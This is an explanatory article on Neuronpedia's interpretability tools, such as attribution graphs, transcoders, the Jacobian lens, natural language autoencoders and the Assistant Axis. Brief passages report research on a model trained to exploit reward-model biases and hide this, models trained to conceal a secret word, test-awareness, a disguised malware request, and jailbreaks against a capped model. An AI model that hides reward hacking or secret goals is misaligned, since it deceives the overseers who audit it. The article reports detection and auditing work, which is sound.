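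In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment and measured the probabilities. They found California features by making a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and that of "Sacramento" rose from at most 3.6% to 30.3%.

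Lin calls his results "pretty strong evidence", but not proof, that the model represents the state separately from the request for a capital and that later layers can combine the two. The results don't show how much the normal answer depends on these steps. Gemma's graph also has shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin, which the model might use for part or even most of its answer. Setting the Texas features to zero, instead of pushing them to negative values, would give a better idea of their share. As with all strong steering, the large changes in Hanna and colleagues' experiment may push features to values they never reach in ordinary text.

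The row of arrows is also a simplification. In Hanna and colleagues' labelled graph, one group of capital features is active on the word "capital", which comes before "Dallas" in the prompt. A transformer like Gemma can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so the Texas features can't have activated that group. A more accurate picture probably has two routes that meet at the end of the prompt, as in the invented graph above.

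The exact wrong answer a model gives can also be hard to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a feature for numbers ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 with 98 instead of 95. One possible explanation is that the model used the remaining 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But then suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. Similarly, "Albany" shows that the model was still producing a capital, but there may be no good explanation of why it gave that one.

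### The public circuit tracer

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public version on 29 May. Hanna and Piotrowski had written the open-source library, circuit-tracer, as participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Decode Research built the Neuronpedia interface. A user enters a prompt, waits a few seconds and gets a graph with a shareable link. The link also saves which nodes the user has selected and how those nodes are grouped. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June and more than 7,000 by August.

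At first the site could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, using Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. Researchers who used other models or software could upload their own graphs. Uploaded graphs need a common file format, so Neuronpedia published one based on Anthropic's, with one part for the graph and another for details of the features. Researchers can paste a file into a validator, which lists errors, missing fields and optional fields they could add. Lin's early examples are Goodfire's graph for GPT-2 Small and EleutherAI's graph for a small four-layer model. The site also shows Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights aren't public, so users can study these graphs but not make new ones.

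In August 2025 the site added Qwen3-4B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Prompts were limited to 64 tokens, though Lin planned to raise the limit once the software used less memory. Sixty-four tokens are enough for a question about Dallas but not for most reasoning or conversation. Longer prompts are harder to trace because the number of active features grows with length, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with its square. At a hundred features per token, a 64-token prompt has 6,400 active features and about 20 million possible pairs. The library therefore follows connections back from at most 7,500 features by default. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing times with this limit range from seconds for Qwen3-0.6B to a minute or two for Qwen3-14B.

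Later updates made it easier to compare graphs. Since November 2025, users have been able to edit a graph's prompt and generate a new version, or switch a Gemma 2 2B graph between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. A feature that has the same role in both graphs is probably less likely to be an artefact of one type of transcoder.

#### Support for other models

In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced that the library now worked with any model in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software for open models. The user has to write a short mapping specifying where the model's parts are. Neuronpedia also began offering graphs for Gemma 3.

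"Any model" has an important condition, which Decode Research's *Releases* states in its notes on that version: somebody must already have trained transcoders for the model. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a page on the main index of Python software, lists those that work with the library:

| Model | Transcoders |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer and cross-layer |
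| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Cross-layer |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer |

Training new transcoders can be expensive. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. One with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. A university group could probably afford the smaller one, but the largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

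Since February 2026 the library has also been able to trace back from something other than likely next tokens, such as the difference between two possible answers. In the Dallas example, a graph of the difference between "Austin" and "Houston" would leave out features that raise both equally, such as a feature for cities in Texas.

### The five-organisation comparison

In August 2025, Neuronpedia published *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a long post on the state of this research. Its 18 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research. According to Lin, four of the teams split up the training and testing of eleven types of transcoder, which would have been slow for one team.

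Their main tests used GPT-2 Small. They trained each transcoder on 100 million tokens and measured replacement scores on 260 prompts. They gave each type of transcoder about the same number of parameters, since a cross-layer transcoder needs many more per feature.

| Design choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Cross-layer instead of per-layer | Generally better replacement scores, though per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse |
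| Activation function | JumpReLU did best in cross-layer transcoders but needed more tuning, and simpler choices also worked |
| Skip connection (a linear path that bypasses the features) | Lower reconstruction error, but generally worse replacement scores on GPT-2 and some benefit on Llama 3.2 1B |
| Shared weights, to make cross-layer transcoders cheaper | No better than ordinary cross-layer transcoders |
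| Further training to match the whole model's output | A closer match to the output, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705 |

The results for skip connections and further training show that a transcoder can improve by one measure without producing better graphs. Lindsey and colleagues also found that combining sparse transcoders with pruning works best. They recommend training a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

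Cross-layer transcoders do well partly because they shorten the routes through a graph. On a prompt that compares Zagreb and Croatia with Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replaced the chain. When they graphed a single prompt both ways, the average route was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

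Shorter routes are easier to read, but they can leave out steps the model actually takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate on this point, despite its better score. The August comparison is therefore good evidence about which transcoders leave less to error nodes, but much weaker evidence about which describe the model best.

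#### Replications on small models

The post also collected graphs that several groups had made of small open models. The graphs reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, including the Texas step in the Dallas example, though they had gaps and some parts that couldn't be interpreted. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examines how GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be above 11. Goodfire chose this task because earlier researchers had already worked out how the model does it.

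Many of the features made sense. One was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. But another promoted even numbers after an odd year, which seems useless for the task. The results also differed somewhat from the earlier study's, mainly because many features responded to only a narrow range of years. Lindsey and colleagues think this narrowness probably comes from how transcoders learn, since the sparsity penalty favors narrow features.

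Addition shows the same problem more clearly. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like the helix, because training rewards them for preserving information but not shape. Both descriptions may predict the right answer to 36 + 59, but only the helix would suggest a general method for adding numbers.

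### Adding attention to the graphs

Because the attention patterns are frozen, these graphs show what information an attention head moved from one token to another, but not why it read from that token. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model will usually continue with "Sally". In Anthropic's graph for such a prompt, edges run from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The graph omits the important step, in which a head finds the token that came after the previous "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the "B" in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

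OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, addressed this by replacing the attention layers as well as the MLPs. Their attention replacement, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active on each token (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, 2025). Each head adds a multiple of one fixed direction, so it resembles an SAE feature and can have its own dashboard. The name of one source on the site, 0-llamascope-2-lorsa-16k-k64, indicates about 16,000 heads for layer 0, with 64 active at a time.

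To decide where to read, a head compares a list of numbers from the current token, the query, with one from each available token, the key. The attention score is their dot product. If features contribute q₁, q₂ and so on to the query, and k₁, k₂ and so on to the key, then:

score = (q₁ + q₂ + …) · (k₁ + k₂ + …) = q₁ · k₁ + q₁ · k₂ + q₂ · k₁ + …

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on each token. If each token has a hundred active features, there are 10,000 pairs, so the user needs a ranking. For each Lorsa node, Neuronpedia lists the individual features and the pairs that contributed most. In the Aunt Sally example, the top pair might be a feature for "Aunt" on the last token and a feature for "the word after Aunt" on "Sally". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes these lists as the reasons a head attends from one position to another.

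Lin and colleagues released the new graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026. Triangles represent Lorsa nodes and circles represent transcoder features. Anthropic had published its own way to trace attention in 2025 in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, where it called attention "a major missing piece" of the earlier method. Both approaches address this gap, but replacing the attention layers also adds another possible source of reconstruction error. For the other models on the site, a graph still doesn't show why a head attended to a particular token, so it may be of little use for tasks that rely mainly on looking things up in the prompt.

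### How often do the graphs work, and how accurate are they?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic researchers who invented the method estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had a transcoder with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neuronpedia's users have less experience and usually smaller transcoders, so their success rate could be lower. But the models they study are also smaller and may do simpler things.

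Error nodes are a common reason for failure. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The errors are worse on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused the request, but the graph couldn't show what in the prompt had led it to refuse. This seriously limits the method's use in safety research, which often studies such prompts.

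A bug in circuit-tracer made error nodes too large in graphs from transcoders with skip connections. This affected some graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. Version 0.3.1, released in January 2026, fixed the bug, and regenerating older graphs of these models corrects the problem.

#### Testing graphs against the original model

A graph with few errors could still misrepresent how the original model works, since a transcoder can learn to produce the right output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by removing features from the original model and measuring how later features changed. The size of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the more important connections, but many individual connections could still be wrong.

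The researchers also made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the version that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with every layer, and the size of an effect became unreliable sooner than its direction. A single edge between nearby layers is therefore more reliable than a long chain, and the graphs are better at showing which features matter than at showing how much they matter.

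The tests of explanations for individual answers were less strict. Anthropic's researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. The predictions that follow from a graph are much more detailed than these tests can check. All these figures also come from Anthropic's own models and cross-layer transcoders, so they may not apply to the per-layer graphs of Gemma that many people see first on Neuronpedia.

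#### Labels, splitting and missing features

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, notes that circuits depend on the quality of the features they use. The problems with labels therefore also affect graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, but people made mistakes too. In the study of addition, they first thought a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was for "the sum ends in 5". They noticed the mistake only because they could plot the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete test for a feature about refusal or deception.

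Splitting makes it hard to generalise from one graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so a supernode labelled "say during" would contain different features on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an "execution trace", a record of what a program did on one input. A researcher who wants to know how a model adds or recalls state capitals in general has to compare many graphs, and there is no standard way to merge them.

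The graphs show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being switched off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks about an unfamiliar name. When the name is familiar, other features suppress them and the model answers, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves them out. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an invented name such as Michael Batkin. They focused on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair.

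## What does the site offer besides sparse autoencoder features?

During 2026 Neuronpedia added six tools that need neither SAEs nor transcoders.

| Tool | Added in 2026 | What it shows | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis | January | How far a conversation moves a model from its usual assistant character | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Natural language autoencoders | May | A written description of the activations on one token | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and a small Qwen model |
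| HeadVis | June | Which tokens each attention head reads from | 37 models |
| Jacobian lens | July | Words that an activation makes the model more likely to write | Ready-made lenses for 36 models |
| Neuron pages | November | When each MLP neuron is active | Nine models at launch |
| ICA Lens | November | Directions found by a statistical method | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5 2B in the original study |

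### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at one layer into a ranked list of tokens. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the model's middle layers. When Neuronpedia tried a similar question on a Qwen model, the lens ranked "spiders" first.

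A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the final layer's stream, both on the same token and on later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number at the final layer per unit of change in one number at layer ℓ. The effects differ between prompts, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, tokens t, and tokens t′ at or after t

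lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, W is the model's output matrix, norm is its final rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The average leaves out most effects specific to one prompt and keeps the concept's general tendency to make the model output a word.

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every list of numbers unchanged, the formula becomes softmax(W × norm(h_ℓ)). This is the logit lens, an older method that reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. It works well in late layers but less well in early ones, where the model may store the same concept along a different direction.

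As a toy example, suppose the stream has two numbers and h = (3, 0). The output matrix has the row (1, 0) for "web" and (0, 1) for "spider". Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "web" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0. Suppose later layers mostly move the first number into the second, so that J has the rows (0.2, 0) and (0.9, 1). Then Jh = (0.6, 2.7), and "spider" has the higher score.

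Another older method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to match the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer, because it learns what usually follows from an activation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the averaged Jacobian, or average slope, would equal the slope of the best-fitting line if activations followed a bell curve. The two differ for other distributions.

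#### Swapping one concept for another

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, so users can also edit activations with it. To replace "spider" with "ant", the method splits the stream into three parts and exchanges two coefficients:

h = a × v_spider + b × v_ant + rest

h′ = b × v_spider + a × v_ant + rest

After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered "6" instead of "8". Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

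The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers tested this by also swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

Swaps are less reliable for other concepts. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. On Neuronpedia, it is easy to steer smaller models too hard, and users get better results by swapping in fewer layers.

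#### What a word in the list means

A word can appear in the lens without affecting the model's next step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 two tasks about a Spanish passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both, and they replaced it with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

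A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked it for a line's length. Something's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't tracking it.

The lens has other known gaps:

- It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to fix this by building a direction from the text of a longer phrase.
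- Roughly the first third of the layers give noisy lists, and the last few mostly give the next token.
- Some lists in the middle layers make no sense either, and nobody has measured how often.
- A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't say how the three are related.

The lens may still be useful for finding hidden behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens even on unrelated questions. They never appeared for a normal model, and the logit lens didn't show them in the trained one. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to count, and an auditor looking for an unknown problem would have to notice them among many others.

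#### Independent tests

One attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens ranked the model's next token better in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It also did better on later tokens, which the Jacobian lens should be good at predicting. The first Jacobian lens was computed from only 30 text samples, but using 150 made almost no difference.

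This is a good reason to use the logit lens on GPT-2, where it is known to work unusually well, but it is weaker evidence about larger models. Predicting upcoming tokens also doesn't test whether a lens can find an intermediate step that the model doesn't write out, such as "spider". *JLence*, another independent project, rebuilt the method and its experiments for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

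Anthropic also invited an outside researcher to review the paper. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen3.6 27B, using a lens made from only 25 text samples. The reviewer found strong evidence that models keep intermediate results in directions that many later computations share. The reviewer described the lens as a rough way to find those directions, with some false positives, and said it was better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In October, Neuronpedia added a revised version called the J++ Lens, which it advertises as better.

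### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in prose, so it can express relations that a list of tokens can't. On Neuronpedia, users chat with a model, select a token and get a description of the activations there. The descriptions from the first two NLAs usually have three paragraphs, two about the context and one about the token. Users can also edit the model's reply, for example by changing "cat" to "dog", and read the description for the new word. According to Lin and Chanin, the API allows 120 requests an hour by default, each for up to 16 tokens.

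#### How the training works

The method, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, trains the autoencoder's two models together: a verbalizer, which writes the description, and a reconstructor, which turns it back into an activation. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor is a copy of the original model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. Training has four steps:

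1. Claude writes summaries of many texts. Both models first learn from pairs of a summary and the activation at the end of the text.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of a new activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used groups of eight for an NLA on Qwen3-8B.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward for a closer match.
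4. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the best in the group, with a penalty for moving too far from its first version. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) gives the reward as:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, both scaled to a length of 1. The reward therefore equals 2 × (cosine similarity) − 2. A perfect match scores 0, a cosine similarity of 0.9 scores −0.2, and directions at right angles score −2. The scaling discards the activation's size, so the reward does not train the verbalizer to describe how strong the activation was.

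#### Why the descriptions can be wrong

The reward does not check whether a description is true, so the verbalizer can invent details, which researchers call confabulation. For example, the verbalizer might describe a token as part of "a passage about *Great Expectations*, published in 1859". If the reconstructor uses the novel's name and ignores the date, the wrong date does not lower the reward. The first training step may make this worse, because it teaches the verbalizer to write as if it were summarising a text, although its only input is an activation.

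A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that any particular sentence in a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Chalnev, who developed the same idea independently. Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But simple classifiers trained on the activations were better at sorting them into categories. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval result mostly confirmed "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

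Changing the activations and checking whether the description changes is a better test, but it also has limits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses experiments on whether a model represents that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from this awareness, and the descriptions changed as expected. These results show that something inside the model tracks the difference between a test and real use, but not that "the model believes this is a test" is the right description of it.

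Tests with a known answer are more convincing. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the difference to an NLA. The NLA's descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes another test, in which an NLA has to identify a writer's native language from a model's activations on an English essay. Lin and Chanin had asked contributors for tests like these in May, when few existed.

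The quality of an NLA probably also depends on the size of its model. In July Neuronpedia added an NLA that contributor Andy Xu had trained for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It worked surprisingly well on simple concepts, but Neuronpedia's staff couldn't get it to show more complex ones, such as a rhyme the model was planning. Gurnee and colleagues regard NLAs and the Jacobian lens as complementary, since the lens takes much less compute and is less likely to produce made-up details. It would make sense to use an NLA to suggest an explanation, then check it with a swap or a classifier.

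### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is a single direction that measures how closely a chat model keeps to its usual helpful character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) mapped how several open models represent different characters and found the default assistant towards one end of the main direction in which these differ. Steering models towards the other end made them more likely to claim to be someone else, and extreme steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The axis is also present before chat training, when it promotes human characters such as consultants and coaches.

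Lu and colleagues found that movement along the axis predicts "persona drift", in which a model slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour unlike its usual character. They limit drift with activation capping, which Neuronpedia's steering page offers as Projection Cap. Capping adjusts the model's activations only when they drift past a set limit, whereas ordinary steering changes them at every token.

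Neuronpedia's demonstration shows replies from an ordinary and a capped version of Llama 3.3 70B. Users can try the prepared conversations or write their own. Anthropic, which worked with Neuronpedia on the demonstration, says users can also view the model's activations along the axis. Chanin and colleagues say the capped model is less prone to harmful and sycophantic replies and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They say it is "not unbreakable" and invite users to try to break it.

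The axis measures a change of character, not harm. A user who asks for a story told by a pirate would probably move the model along it, while a harmful answer in a calm, professional tone might not. Similarly, on Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens often ranked "disclaimer" and "fictional" high when the model drifted from its character, but also when the researchers had told it to play a role.

In October Neuronpedia added the Drift Calibrator, a research interface from the MIT Media Lab. *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a similar interface from the same lab, with a circular chart of the chatbot's current traits and a panel that tracks them over the conversation. The paper reports that the interface gave users a more accurate sense of how the chatbot's behaviour was changing.

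### HeadVis

Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic developed HeadVis, a tool that shows which earlier tokens an attention head reads from. Most of Neuronpedia's attribution graphs don't explain this because they freeze the attention patterns. HeadVis pages describe the model's original heads, so they don't require training a replacement for the attention layers.

Lin and Chanin demonstrate it with an induction head in Qwen3.5-0.8B. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and reads from the token after that copy, which makes the model more likely to write that token next. The Aunt Sally prompt requires this same process. Their example text repeats the name of a beetle, "Glenea anticepunctata", several times. When the user points at a token in a later copy of the name, orange lines lead back to the token that followed it in earlier copies. Grey lines show which later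 tokens read from the selected one.

Qwen3.5-0.8B has 192 attention heads (24 layers of 8), so finding an induction head by browsing would be slow. The Head Finder ranks heads by measures that Neuronpedia has already computed. One of these, the induction score, is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token after the previous copy of the current one. A head that gave that token 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention in three cases would score 0.8. Each head's page also shows how much attention the head gives to the current token, and which tokens most often attend or receive attention.

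An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what information it moves or whether the model's answer depends on that head. A head with a high induction score could still have little effect on a particular output, which can be checked by switching the head off. The Head Finder finds only the kinds of behaviour that someone has defined a score for. Neuronpedia computed the data on one general text collection, so a head that specialises in something rare in that collection may look inactive.

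### Back to individual neurons

In November, Neuronpedia added pages for 8.6 million MLP neurons, along with 1.3 million "community explanations". If each explanation covers a different neuron, about 15% of the neurons have one. Because 1.3 million is far too many for volunteers to have written by hand, contributors probably generated most of them with language models, so the usual doubts about such explanations apply. An explanation may also cover only a neuron's positive activations or only its negative ones.

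Graphs made of neurons have no error nodes, and the strongest evidence that they can work comes from Arora and colleagues. In their test of subject-verb agreement, they looked for small groups of neurons, or circuits, that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb, as in "the parents are". They gave each neuron a score:

score = a × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, and m is how much the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. To calculate the second factor, they froze the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts, much as is done in attribution graphs. They call this method RelP. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight models, applies a similar change to the Jacobian lens.

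To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues kept its neurons and set all the others to their average activations:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

If the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs is 4 points in the full model, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0 with every neuron set to its average, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A second test removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should leave almost no gap. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, and circuits with the same number of SAE features did no better.

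The SAEs in the comparison may have been easy to match, because they came from the Llama Scope collection, which Jørgensen and Hansen had trouble steering with. Experiments with Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope supported the same conclusion, which makes this less of a concern. However, the sentences were short and followed fixed templates. The connections between neurons were also much less compact than the neurons themselves, and keeping faithfulness above 80% took about 100,000 connections.

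Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. They found 257 important neurons, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched most answers from the capital to the state.

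These results show that researchers can trace at least some circuits through neurons directly, and that individual neurons can have large, understandable effects. They are weaker evidence that a person could understand the whole circuit, since the explanation of the Dallas question leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that full circuits still have too many neurons to interpret easily. Like most attribution graphs, these circuits also do not explain attention.

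### ICA Lens

ICA Lens, which Neuronpedia introduced in the same November post, looks for directions that don't line up with neurons, without training an SAE. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals. It scales all activations to the same length, subtracts the average and evens out the variation in different directions. It then looks for directions along which the distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve.

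One measure of this is excess kurtosis:

excess kurtosis = average of z⁴ − 3

Here z is the value along a direction, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A bell curve scores 0. A direction that is on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest scores about 95, because its rare high values are far from the average. Random directions in a model score close to 0, probably because they mix many unrelated signals, so a high score suggests that a direction responds to something specific.

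A user can enter a sentence and see which directions are active on each word. In one of Liu and Han's examples, "bank" activates different mixtures in passages about money and about rivers. SAE features tend to peak on a single token or a short phrase, but these directions vary more smoothly across related words such as "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash". Many of the directions have no close match among SAE features, but some do. For example, a direction for conditional repetition in GPT-2 Small has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with its nearest feature.

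Liu and Han also tested whether the directions are useful. A classifier that used only a few of them did about as well as one that used SAE features. Removing a few directions linked to a topic affected that topic strongly and others relatively little, but removing 500 caused much more unintended damage. The method is better suited to small, targeted changes than to fully replacing a large SAE. It can find no more independent directions than there are numbers in the residual stream, which limits it to 768 in GPT-2 Small. One of Bloom's SAEs has 24,576 features. If GPT-2 Small stores more than 768 concepts, some of them have to share a direction.

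## Who uses the site, and which research did it make easier?

In June 2025 Lin announced that Neuronpedia had received a record 100,000 API calls in one day. Visitors had also made almost 5,000 attribution graphs in the two weeks since the circuit tracer's launch. They made only about 2,000 more by August, so the pace had probably fallen from over 300 a day to roughly 40. Neuronpedia's later announcements mostly give figures for the site's contents, such as the number of features and attention heads, rather than the number of people using it.

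The number of users is hard to estimate from these figures. A program that downloads a source of 16,384 features one at a time makes 16,384 calls, so six such programs could account for nearly all of the recorded calls. The figures also miss people who use Neuronpedia's data elsewhere. For example, *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an independent web page for chatting with a model and viewing its Jacobian lens, uses lenses that Neuronpedia computed from 1,000 prompts each. In April 2026, Neuronpedia's code had 794 stars (bookmarks) and 98 forks (copies) on the code-sharing site GitHub, but these are only weak evidence of use.

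### Labs, researchers, students and coding agents

AI companies and research groups use the site to publish their work. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 37 releases. Anthropic and its fellowship programme produced at least seven of them, OpenMOSS three, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI two each. At least eight came from people who have helped build or run Neuronpedia, including five from Chanin and two from Bloom, so the total somewhat overstates outside demand.

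Academics and independent researchers mostly use what is already on the site. Some come from other fields. For example, Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied a method from systems biology to the site's graphs, and the MIT Media Lab's Drift Calibrator is research on user interfaces.

The site also tries to attract beginners. Its 2024 launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, invited readers to explore the features of GPT-2 Small, list interesting ones and comment on them. Zach Goldfine, a student in ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, built a program to repeat published interpretability experiments on other models. His first replication, a draft, tests findings from an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts on six open models with one to nine billion parameters. The program can run on a laptop, so the site mainly provided publicity. Lin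 and colleagues featured it in their newsletter and plan to list its replications in the Interpretability Explorer, their directory of tools and papers.

Goldfine's instructions are for coding agents. The user asks Claude Code or Codex to replicate a paper on a chosen model and submit the results. Neuronpedia's staff encourage this. In March 2025 Lin reported that Claude Code had built a new steering app from Neuronpedia's code after a single prompt. It isn't clear how many of the site's API calls come from agents. If the share is large and growing, the number of calls will become an even worse guide to how many people use the site.

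### What a researcher saves

*Announcing Neuronpedia* lists several engineering tasks that slowed research on SAEs in 2024, including making and storing dashboards, labelling features and running servers to test them. The table compares the work needed to study one feature with and without the site.

| Step | With Neuronpedia | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| See the top examples | Open the feature's page | Run millions of tokens through the model and the SAE |
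| See the promoted tokens | Read them on the same page | Multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix |
| Get a label | Read the stored one or request another | Send the examples to a language model, for about a cent |
| Try a new text | Type it into the test box | Load the model and the SAE, usually on a graphics processor |
| Steer the model | Move a slider and send a message | Write code that changes the activations as the model runs |
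| Share the result | Send a link | Publish the code and data |

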